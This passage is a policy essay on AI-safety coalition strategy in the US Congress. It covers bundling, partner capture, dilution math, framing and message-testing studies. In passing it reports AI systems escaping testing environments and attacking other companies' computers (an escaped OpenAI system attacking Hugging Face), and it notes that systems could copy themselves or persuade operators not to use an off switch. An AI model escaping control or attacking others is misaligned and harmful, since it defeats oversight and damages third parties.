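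By mid-June the package was also to include the App Store Accountability Act, according to Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (2026). The House had its own child-safety package, which lacked the "duty of care" that Blackburn considered essential. On July 20 she and Cruz met President Trump, who did not endorse her proposal, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). Cruz told Trump that the package could not realistically pass the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

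### Narrow bills in the same Congress

Smaller bills than Blackburn's package also did badly, so its size may not be to blame. KOSA passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 as part of a package on children's safety and privacy, then died in the House before anyone tied it to preemption. On September 30, 2026, Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Its co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected on free speech grounds, though he had voted for the bill in committee that summer.

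Frontier rules did no better on their own. In September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that covered only catastrophic risk. According to Stan, it would have required companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let them challenge a blocked release in court. The bill still included preemption, and the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. The talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

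Bundling can explain some of the objections to Blackburn's package, especially those from child-safety and free-speech groups, but not why Congress passed almost nothing on AI. The separate bills met the same obstacles: few working days before an election, disagreement between the chambers and a committee chair who could block them. By Cruz's count, the only major AI bill that had become law in that Congress was his own ban on publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent. That law was narrow, but it also had few organised opponents, so its success is weak evidence that narrow frontier bills can pass.

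### The superintelligence ban

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that bundles in another way. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place
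- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban

All of this concerns one issue, so it isn't vote trading. A legislator who cares mainly about children or jobs gets little in return for a yes vote. Sanders had tried a wider agenda in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their bill would have stopped the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. That law had to protect working families, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The bill would also have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections.

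The September bill has a clearer purpose, but combining several remedies can lose votes even when they address the same danger. A conservative who fears superintelligence may reject a new federal department. Someone else may accept the department and the ban but not a pause on systems that already exist. If 60 per cent of legislators supported each of the three main parts, and their opinions on the parts were independent, only about 22 per cent would support all three. The true figure would be higher, because people who like one part probably like the others. But it can't exceed support for the least popular part unless some legislators accept something they dislike to get the rest.

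Other problems would remain if Sanders and Casar split the bill. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That could cover some current models, and AI companies would fight a ban on those even in a shorter bill. In November 2026, Reason reported that Casar had made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

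Other sponsors have also been moving towards bills that cover only frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three such proposals under consideration in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. Dropping preemption removes the clause that had divided safety groups from many of their partners, but also what Cruz and the companies wanted in exchange. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far.

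## How partners can dilute or take over the agenda

A coalition can lose its focus on catastrophic risk even while campaigning for a bill that covers only frontier AI. It may spread its effort over more issues (priority dilution), or partners with more members, money or staying power may take control of its decisions (agenda capture).

Dilution and takeover can each happen without the other. If ten equal partners each add an issue, they dilute the agenda even though none of them controls it. If a union pays for most of a campaign for one audit bill, the agenda stays narrow, but the union may be able to decide alone when to settle.

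A diluted agenda can still mean more total work on a safety group's issue. Suppose the group has four lobbyists who work only on frontier AI, and it joins a coalition whose 20 lobbyists, including those four, spend a quarter of their time on the subject. The share of effort falls from 100 to 25 per cent, but the amount rises from four lobbyists' work to five. The amount would fall only if the share dropped below a fifth.

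### How partners gain control

The classic study of capture, the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), examines the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. To win over suspicious local interests, the agency handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation. The Federation mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to head off a threat to its survival.

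The new partners defended the agency in Washington, but their supporters inside it also changed its policies. These supporters persuaded the agency to give up a plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and turned it against other federal agencies that worked with farmers, including one that helped poor tenants. Co-optation may not explain everything. *Power Plays*, a later history of the agency, puts more weight on open conflict and "ruthless domination".

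Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, outsiders get titles and public responsibility but little power, as when a coalition lists a union on its letterhead. In informal co-optation, powerful outsiders get a real say, often without public acknowledgement, as when a coalition privately clears every negotiating position with the union.

Kevin Hula's *Lobbying Together* (1999), a study of interest-group coalitions in Washington, helps identify which partners could take over a coalition's agenda. Core members care about the whole campaign and supply most of the work and money. Others join to obtain one provision. Peripheral members, who join mainly for information or to show their supporters that they are active, seldom ask for much. A partner that wants one provision may dilute the agenda but is unlikely to take over the coalition unless it moves into the core.

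Together, the two studies suggest how a safety group could lose control of a coalition it founded:

1. The founders lack something, such as members in important districts, and a large partner supplies it.
2. The partner asks for a place in the coalition's decisions and gets one.
3. Its staff take on more of the routine work, and new members join because of its issue.
4. The founders can no longer afford to lose the partner.
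5. The partner decides what the coalition demands or refuses, perhaps only by hinting that it might leave.

Nobody has to act in bad faith at any of these steps. Controlling what a coalition opposes can also matter as much as controlling what it demands. Check My Ads' letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* granted that the draft had worthwhile provisions but argued that Congress could pass them "whenever it likes", which few people who expect dangerous AI soon would accept.

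### Issues that everyone leaves to someone else

Partners can also neglect an issue they sincerely support. For her 2007 book *Affirmative Advocacy*, the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 American organisations that represent women, people of colour and people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them. In the survey, she asked how active each organisation had been on four issues. For women's groups, these were violence against women, which could affect any woman; affirmative action in higher education, which mainly affects better-off women; welfare reform, which affects poor women; and Social Security, which affects almost everyone.

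Most organisations did significantly less about the problems of their most disadvantaged members than about other problems, even when the former affected more people. Of 66 economic justice groups, only eight had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services. Strolovitch writes in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power* that officers often assumed another organisation would deal with such an issue, or that work on other issues would help indirectly.

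Coalitions should be a good remedy for this neglect, and organisations were somewhat more likely to use them for the neglected issues. But they put less money and energy into those coalitions than into coalitions on other subjects. Strolovitch found that they often made only symbolic efforts on the neglected issues and saved their best work for the issues they considered central.

Catastrophic risk differs from the issues in the survey because it threatens everyone, including the most powerful members of every group. But groups could still use the same excuses to neglect it. A union could leave extinction risk to the AI safety groups, or assume that any restraint on AI companies will reduce the danger. A coalition of 50 organisations could therefore list reducing catastrophic risk among its demands while only three or four members work on it.

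### A break-even rule

Advocates can compare a diluted coalition with a focused one by estimating

value = chance of winning × share of the win that reduces catastrophic risk.

Suppose a narrow coalition has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and 90 per cent of what it wins would reduce catastrophic risk. Its expected value is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09. A broad coalition with a 30 per cent chance of winning has the same expected value if 30 per cent of what it wins would reduce catastrophic risk, since 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09. Being three times as likely to win makes up for a two-thirds drop in the share that reduces catastrophic risk.

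These numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how well the narrow coalition would do alone. The table keeps the broad coalition's chance at 30 per cent and the narrow coalition's share at 90 per cent.

| Narrow coalition's chance of winning | Share the broad coalition needs to do as well |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% |

The less likely someone thinks a narrow campaign is to succeed, the more dilution of the agenda they should accept, but they should accept little if they think it has a fair chance.

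Counting chapters can understate the share. If one of a law's ten chapters contains every frontier rule the advocates wanted, the relevant share is close to the narrow coalition's 90 per cent, not 10 per cent. The other nine chapters affect the share only if they weaken the frontier rules or make them harder to enforce.

The rule also doesn't account for harmful provisions. If a clause in the broad coalition's law undoes a third of its benefit, the useful share falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the value from 0.09 to 0.06. Narrow bills can contain such clauses too. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were discussing a "duty of care" in September 2026 that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The preemption clause that Stan reported in the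 same draft could cancel some of the benefit if a state would otherwise have passed stricter rules for frontier models.

The calculation also omits that a weak law can use up a political opening. Suppose Congress will return to the subject only if it has passed nothing, and the second attempt has a 20 per cent chance of producing a law with a share of 0.9. The second chance adds 0.162 to the narrow coalition's value and 0.126 to the broad coalition's, because the broad coalition is more likely to have already passed a weaker law. This brings the narrow coalition's total to 0.252 and the broad coalition's to 0.216, so the narrow coalition is better.

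Later amendments can reverse this result. If there is a 25 per cent chance that legislators will strengthen the broad coalition's law, raising its share from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected share becomes 0.45 and the value rises from 0.09 to 0.135. But legislators could also weaken the law. Advocates therefore need to judge whether a first law usually makes a second one easier, and they have very few frontier AI laws to learn from.

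### Leicht's case that a movement will drift

Leicht thinks even a successful popular movement for AI safety would drift away from catastrophic risk, for reasons particular to the subject. This objection goes beyond the suspicion that donors manufactured the movement.

Leicht argues that people join a movement because of its broad ideas and specific demands, and judge its success by whether the demands are met. If leaders change a demand, members may feel betrayed and the movement may split. But useful AI safety policy has to change often, he argues, because it depends on facts such as how good Chinese models are and whether developers gain more from using computing power to train a model or to run it. He says that a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a training threshold of about 10²⁵ operations would now be stuck with an unworkable demand.

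The second difficulty is that nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths to justify switching from seat belts to speed limits. Some apparent victories may even make things worse. For example, if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally, the public may relax although the danger remains.

Leicht expects related causes to take over a safety movement that lacks stable demands or a visible measure of progress. Many members will have joined because they dislike large companies or worry about jobs, discrimination or the environment. These causes offer clearer things to do, so leaders who can't explain what safety requires next will gradually turn to them. Politicians can then satisfy the movement with rules that do little about catastrophic risk.

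Pressure to recruit could speed this up. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, but that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern. Organisers who emphasise these nearer harms will attract people who care about jobs and mental health and who reasonably expect the movement to work on those problems.

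The argument is weaker on whether demands become obsolete. The details of good policy change quickly, but the demand that outsiders test powerful models has changed much less. Lawmakers can also write a threshold into law and let officials adjust it, so a movement need not campaign for each new number. The EU AI Act still uses the 10²⁵ threshold that Leicht gives as an example of an obsolete demand. The FRONTIER Act, which he supported, starts at 10²⁶.

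Failures can be visible even if successes are not. Since Leicht wrote in 2025, AI systems have escaped from testing environments and attacked other companies' computers, so campaigners now have incidents to count. But a year with few reported incidents would not prove that the danger had fallen, and companies might have hidden their failures.

Most of the organisers Transformer interviewed dispute Leicht's starting point. Alex McCoy of Humans First said Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and organised constituencies will shape the result. If safety advocates stay out, he said, their concerns "will be left out". John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, shares the advocates' priority but thinks they must take "side roads" through people's worries about children and data centres, because the direct route has left them stuck. Under the break-even rule, his view places the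 narrow coalition near the top of the table, where its chance of success is so low that even a small share of a broad win is an improvement. Leicht thinks expert advocacy has a better chance than that, and that the share from a broad win could fall almost to zero.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a clear case of dilution, because the agenda widened with each new host. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on the risks of frontier AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

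| Summit | Title | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Seven themes, among them skills, inclusion, science, economic development and "safe and trusted AI" |

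By the Paris summit, safety had become part of one of five themes. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security and gave too little practical clarity on global governance. At the New Delhi summit, safety was one of seven themes.

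Leicht predicts this drift, but a popular movement did not cause it. Governments, companies and invited experts ran the summits, so keeping the public out does not keep an agenda narrow. Each host could choose its own subjects, and hosts wanted investment and prestige as well as safety, so the change was not simply a matter of new partners outvoting the original ones. The Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation also made any new agreement on catastrophic risk harder after January 2025, and would have done so even at a summit devoted only to that risk.

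Some of the work begun at Bletchley survived because it did not depend on the next host's agenda. Participants had backed an international scientific report on AI safety, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The experts published full editions shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The report kept its subject because it had a separate mandate and staff, though no company or government has to act on it.

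### The letter of September 2026

The September 2026 letter to the Senate is a good counterexample to Leicht's argument. The letter, published by ARI, warns that frontier AI carries serious catastrophic risks and "plausibly existential" ones. The signatories included consumer and family groups, as well as Common Cause and Issue One, which work mainly on American democracy. None of these groups exists to prevent extinction, yet the letter has only one sentence on all other AI issues.

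Seven months earlier, on February 4, ARI (2026) had published a coalition letter with a very different emphasis. It marked the coming anniversary of Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what users post. The letter described harm to American families from "addictive and abusive" platforms and urged the Senate not to create a similar protection by preempting state AI laws. Between the two letters, ARI's coalition work moved towards catastrophic risk.

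The summer's AI incidents probably explain much of this change. Signing also takes little effort, and organisations that endorse a sentence about existential risk may do nothing more about it, as we would expect from Strolovitch's survey. The letter shows that a broad membership can accept a narrow text, but not how the members would divide a budget.

One of the letter's three demands, that states stay free to go further than Congress, also suits the partners particularly well, because it would protect state laws on consumers and children as well as those on catastrophic risk. A safety group that might have accepted preemption in return for strong federal audits has now signed a letter opposing that trade. Whether the partners persuaded the group or it agreed from the start, the letter limits what it can accept without embarrassment.

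Other recent campaigns also fit Leicht's prediction poorly. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). That demand was narrow enough that anyone could check whether it had been met. A youth-led group with a much wider agenda, including deepfakes and product design, still listed preventing catastrophic risk first among its four main goals (Gold, 2026, *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*). The order of a list is weak evidence of where a group will put its effort, but the added issues did not push catastrophic risk off the agenda.

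### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics of the AI safety movement have long feared that talk of future catastrophe dilutes concern about AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. If people's capacity for concern is limited, each side in a broad coalition has reason to resent the other's publicity.

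Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing, as a control. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely and how serious various outcomes would be.

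News about existential risk led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. In the third, the rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

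The least reassuring result came from the second experiment, in which news about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and the third experiment, which had more participants, found no such effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which is a little stronger than these mixed results support. But the results give no good reason to think that warning people about extinction makes them stop caring about discrimination or jobs.

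The experiments address only part of a coalition's problem. Participants could worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas a Senate committee that spends a day on chatbots can't spend that day on frontier models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open how institutions allocate funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Catastrophic-risk advocates also need to know whether years of campaigning about present harms would lower concern about extinction, and the experiments can't show this because participants read only a few headlines about extinction, once.

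### Safeguards and their record

Partners can guard against dilution by writing down the least they will accept before they negotiate. The September letter, for example, calls its three demands "the minimum threshold" for a federal framework. With a written minimum, members can see when their negotiators have given too much away, and legislators can see which concessions would lose the coalition's support. The Senate talks stalled within two weeks, so nobody knows whether the signatories would hold to theirs. A minimum can also be too rigid. If a new kind of model made one of the three demands less useful, 20 organisations would have to agree on a replacement.

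The partners also need rules about who may change the minimum. A safety group could have a veto over the provisions on frontier AI, and a union could have one over the provisions on work. Neither could then trade away the other's main concern, but each veto makes compromise harder.

Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, also based on Strolovitch's research, describes advocacy groups that use special decision rules to keep neglected issues on the agenda and reserve staff and board places for the people affected. It calls these practices a partial corrective. They are evidence that organisations can recognise the problem, but better-run organisations may be more likely to adopt them, so the practices may not fully explain any better results.

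Exit rights allow a partner to leave, or to stay out of one campaign, without penalty. They work only if the partner has kept its own money, staff and contacts in Congress. A safety group that has handed all its lobbying to the coalition has the right to leave, but would have to rebuild its own lobbying operation.

In 2007, House sponsors of the Employment Non-Discrimination Act, a bill to ban discrimination against gay workers, removed protection for transgender workers because they thought the full bill would fail. More than 300 organisations refused to support the reduced bill and campaigned together for the original. The House passed the reduced bill anyway, but it died in the Senate. In 2013 the Senate passed a new version that covered transgender workers, though the House never voted on it. The earlier refusal may have made it harder for sponsors to drop transgender workers again, but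 public attitudes had also changed. Similarly, a safety group whose audit rules are removed from a larger bill might not be able to stop the bill by leaving the coalition.

Alliances that end after one vote or on a fixed date avoid some of this trouble. Partners have less time to take over the staff and budget, and each can reconsider before joining the next campaign. The groups that fought the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws did not need a lasting agreement to win.

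Leicht's example of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union shows a drawback of disbanding after winning a shared policy. The campaign united people with very different complaints behind one policy and won the 2016 referendum. The winners then spent years fighting over what leaving should mean, and those who held power at the end decided. Similarly, if an alliance dissolved after Congress passed an audit law, the companies' lobbyists would still be there when officials decided what auditors test and when Congress decided on the regulator's funding each year.

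## How a wider message gains listeners and loses clarity

Partners who agree on one demand still have to explain it to people with different fears. A campaign for audits of frontier models could talk to parents about chatbots, to office workers about their jobs and to churchgoers about human dignity. More people may listen, but they may form different ideas of what the audits are for, or a weaker sense of the danger than a single argument would give them.

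### Four ways to fit a message to an audience

Sociologists use the word "frame" for a movement's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what people should do. Snow, Rochford and colleagues studied two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), they identified four ways organisers connect their frame with the views of possible supporters. The definitions in the table follow *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), a review by two of the same researchers, Benford and Snow. The AI examples are invented.

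| Process | What organisers do | Example from an AI campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Frame bridging | Connect with people who hold compatible views but have no link to the movement | Telling a nuclear arms control group that a race to superintelligence also calls for inspections |
| Frame amplification | Clarify or strengthen a value the audience already holds | "Nobody should gamble with your family's lives without asking you" |
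| Frame extension | Add issues that matter to possible supporters | Promising to campaign on jobs and electricity prices as well as audits |
| Frame transformation | Replace an old understanding with a new one | Arguing that advanced AI is not a tool like a calculator, because it may pursue goals its makers never intended |

A campaign can use bridging and amplification without changing its demands. Transformation requires the most of listeners, because they must change their minds about what AI is. Extension requires less of them but changes what the movement stands for.

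A wide frame can help a coalition recruit. The sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht studied two West German campaigns of the late 1980s and concluded that a frame covering more problems could reach more kinds of groups, provided people could see a plausible connection between the problems. The message "Companies release systems they can't control" plausibly connects a chatbot that harms a child with a model that escapes from a test. It is harder to connect human extinction with the noise from a data centre.

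Benford and Snow also cite studies in which extending a frame led to quarrels inside movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In a study of the American labour movement from 1866 to 1886, Sarah Babb found that ordinary supporters could extend the frame themselves, which made the movement unstable when its leaders disliked the result. These are case studies, so they don't show how often extension causes such problems, but they make it more plausible that newcomers to an AI movement would add demands whether or not its founders agreed, as Leicht expects.

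### When weak reasons dilute strong ones

People often judge a set of reasons by something closer to its average strength than its total, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Suppose a listener hears three reasons for auditing frontier models and would rate them separately at 9, 8 and 2 out of 10. The third reason raises the total from 17 to 19 but lowers the average from 8.5 to about 6.3, so a listener who averages will find the case weaker than if they had heard only the first two.

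*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested this in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. Drug advertisements in the United States list common minor side effects, such as dry mouth, alongside dangerous ones, such as stroke. In the first experiment, half the participants heard a real 78-second advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. The others heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe overall. Printed material about other drugs had the same effect.

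| Drug | Format | Participants | Fall in rated severity when the list included minor side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | Audio advertisement | 804 | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Lunesta | Print advertisement | 400 | 0.25 |
| Abilify | One-page fact box | 399 | 0.37 |
| Concerta | Text with side effects between the benefits | 452 | 0.30 |

The average effect was about 0.29 standard deviations, which is small but consistent. Inattention doesn't seem to explain it, because people who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the major side effects. In a separate test, the order of the major and minor side effects made no clear difference. But when the researchers emphasized the major side effects by printing them in large red type, participants rated the drug's side effects as severely as if the minor ones had been absent. In the example above, a listener who gave each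 of the two strong reasons three times the weight of the weak one would reach an average of about 7.6 instead of 6.3.

The evidence is weaker on how these judgements affect behaviour. In several of the experiments, the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug, although people who thought the side effects were milder tended to like it more. Similarly, a diluted argument about AI might leave listeners less alarmed without changing how they vote.

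If the effect carries over to politics, a leaflet that lists extinction, mass unemployment and dull AI-written adverts could make AI look less dangerous than one that lists only the first two. But listeners disagree about which reasons are weak. For someone who finds extinction far-fetched, mentioning it may weaken a good argument about jobs. A coalition can partly avoid the problem by letting each partner give its own members the reason they find strongest.

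### When listeners picture a chatbot

Someone who uses AI mainly to write emails may agree with every sentence of an argument about superintelligence while picturing a very good chatbot. Advocates mean a system that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, and act on its own for long periods.

The kind of AI people picture affects which remedies they think are enough. An off switch seems adequate for a chatbot but may be useless against a system that can copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators not to use the switch. Campaigning mainly on present harms could lead more people to picture only chatbots and so overestimate such remedies. A parent who learns that chatbots manipulate children has a good reason to support age limits, but no particular reason to ask what systems a company is training and using only internally.

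The phrase "loss of control" is also ambiguous. To a safety researcher, it usually means that no human can stop or correct an AI system. A voter may take it to mean that employers and technology companies use AI on people who have no say. Both would tell a pollster that they worry about losing control of AI, so a poll that finds widespread worry doesn't establish that the public shares the researcher's fear.

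Films offer a familiar picture of uncontrollable AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues warn that films also lead audiences to associate it with charismatic heroes and killer robots, and so with fiction.

### When allies share only a word

Misunderstandings can also hold a coalition together. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes what he calls a conflationary alliance, which depends on people using one word for different things. Applied to "safety", his account goes roughly like this:

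1. The word has several meanings, and different people care about different ones.
2. Somebody says that AI must be safe. Everyone who cares about any of the meanings agrees, and many assume that the others mean what they mean.
3. An alliance forms around the claim. The more meanings the word covers, the larger the alliance can grow.
4. Somebody asks for a definition. A precise answer would satisfy some members and lose others, so people avoid the question.
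5. Alliances that avoid it tend to outlast those that answer it, so the vague word survives.

Suppose 30 groups want AI that stays under human control, 30 want chatbots that don't harm children, and 30 want hiring software that doesn't discriminate. All 90 can sign a statement calling for safe AI, but a statement that defines safety as human control might keep only 30. Members may resist a definition deliberately, to keep all 90 signatures, or out of habit or politeness. Critch doesn't think anyone has to plan it.

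Critch's own evidence concerns the word "consciousness". Between 2008 and 2018 he had long, informal conversations with about 30 people, mostly academics, and later recalled 17 different meanings. More than 80 per cent of those he told about the other answers seemed surprised. One reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought the concept valuable but gave the essay a negative vote because the method could not support its conclusion. Critch had pressed people for detailed descriptions, and people who share a basic meaning might still describe it differently. He says that people also conflate different meanings of "safety", but he doesn't argue for this. Gage's account of what the word means to each American faction is better evidence for that claim.

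A coalition can't put off the definition forever, because a law has to contain one. The June 2026 House draft, for instance, had to define catastrophic risk precisely. A group that had joined to make chatbots safe would have discovered then, perhaps after a year of work, that the main rules didn't address its concern.

A conflationary alliance differs from the agreements Stix and Maas recommended, in which partners support the same policy for different reasons. Its members agree on a word but would write different policies. Partners can find out which kind of agreement they have by drafting a demand specific enough that someone could refuse it.

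### Which messages move people

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on people's concerns, one worry did not consistently crowd out another. But people who worry about something may still do nothing about it, and two recent studies compared how well different messages get people to act.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method keeps people from calling everything important. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran a randomised experiment on 3,467 British adults, who read about different AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. The results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong essay by a technology founder.

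| Theme | American test, rank of six | British test, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | 58 |
| Children | Second | Not listed separately (harm to relationships scored 38) |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | – |
| Inequality and mental health | Among the three weakest | – |
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Extinction | Last | 14 |

The British scores compare harms with one another, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. Extinction still came last in both countries, although Americans aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

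Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Helplessness may be a fourth. Benford and Snow report that activists in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to do anything about it. They kept going by appealing to duty.

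The American results are a little better for catastrophic-risk advocates than they first appear, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. An advocate who wants conservative support for audits could therefore talk about engineered pandemics instead of superintelligence.

Jobs may also be a less useful theme than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Britain, job loss scored well behind environmental harm. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which sets out Social Change Lab's plan for the research, lists the possibility that messages that work in an experiment won't mobilise anyone outside it.

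Neither study tested a message about corporate power on its own. Inequality, the nearest theme in the American test, did poorly overall but was most persuasive among people aged 25 to 34. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that, among protesters, frames worked better when they blamed a specific person or organisation than when they blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. A campaign against one named company might therefore do better than a campaign against "concentrated power", although protesters are not typical voters.

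Both message tests took place before the AI incidents of summer 2026, but the research firm Engagious happened to be running focus groups when the news broke. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script as they heard it.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as grounds for concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the escaped OpenAI system and the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering now seemed plausible to both groups.

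This agrees with Benford and Snow, who argue that a frame's persuasiveness depends partly on whether organisers can point to real-world evidence for it. But Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. A few focus groups can't separate the effects of these changes.

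### Whether support carries over to frontier rules

A message about jobs or children helps catastrophic-risk advocates only if the people it attracts also support rules for frontier models. The most encouraging evidence that many do comes from the first round of the Engagious research, where participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to turn off AI in a crisis. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more regulation" in general.

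Larger surveys found similar results. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people in seven countries on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, whatever the AI was for. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 separate AI worries and found statistical evidence that they are correlated, so someone anxious about jobs is more likely to be anxious about other things AI might do. But making a person more anxious about jobs would not necessarily make them more anxious about extinction.

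People who support moderate rules don't necessarily support drastic ones. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of American voters, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, but also preferred them to an outright ban by 66 to 21. The reported margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, is far too small to change either result.

The poll also asked about data centres, the issue on which AI's opponents have won most often. Support for a ban was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but fell to 38 per cent when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Some opponents of data centres may therefore be open to supporting safety rules. But the safeguards covered worker protections and transparency as well as extreme risks, so voters may have been responding to any of them.

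All this evidence is indirect. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to hear about jobs, children, corporate power or extinction, then asking all of them about the same rules for frontier AI, and asking again some months later.

Such a test would matter because a popular message can lose many of its recruits and still produce more campaigners for frontier rules. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who hear each message, 14 join a campaign after hearing about extinction and 58 after hearing about jobs, the same ratio as in the British scores. If all 14 will work for frontier rules, the message about jobs produces more campaigners for them as long as more than 24 per cent of its recruits will do the same. Far more than 24 per cent of voters tell pollsters that they want such rules, but a smaller share may be willing to give up an evening to campaign for them, especially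 among people who joined to save their jobs.

### Whether to open with extinction

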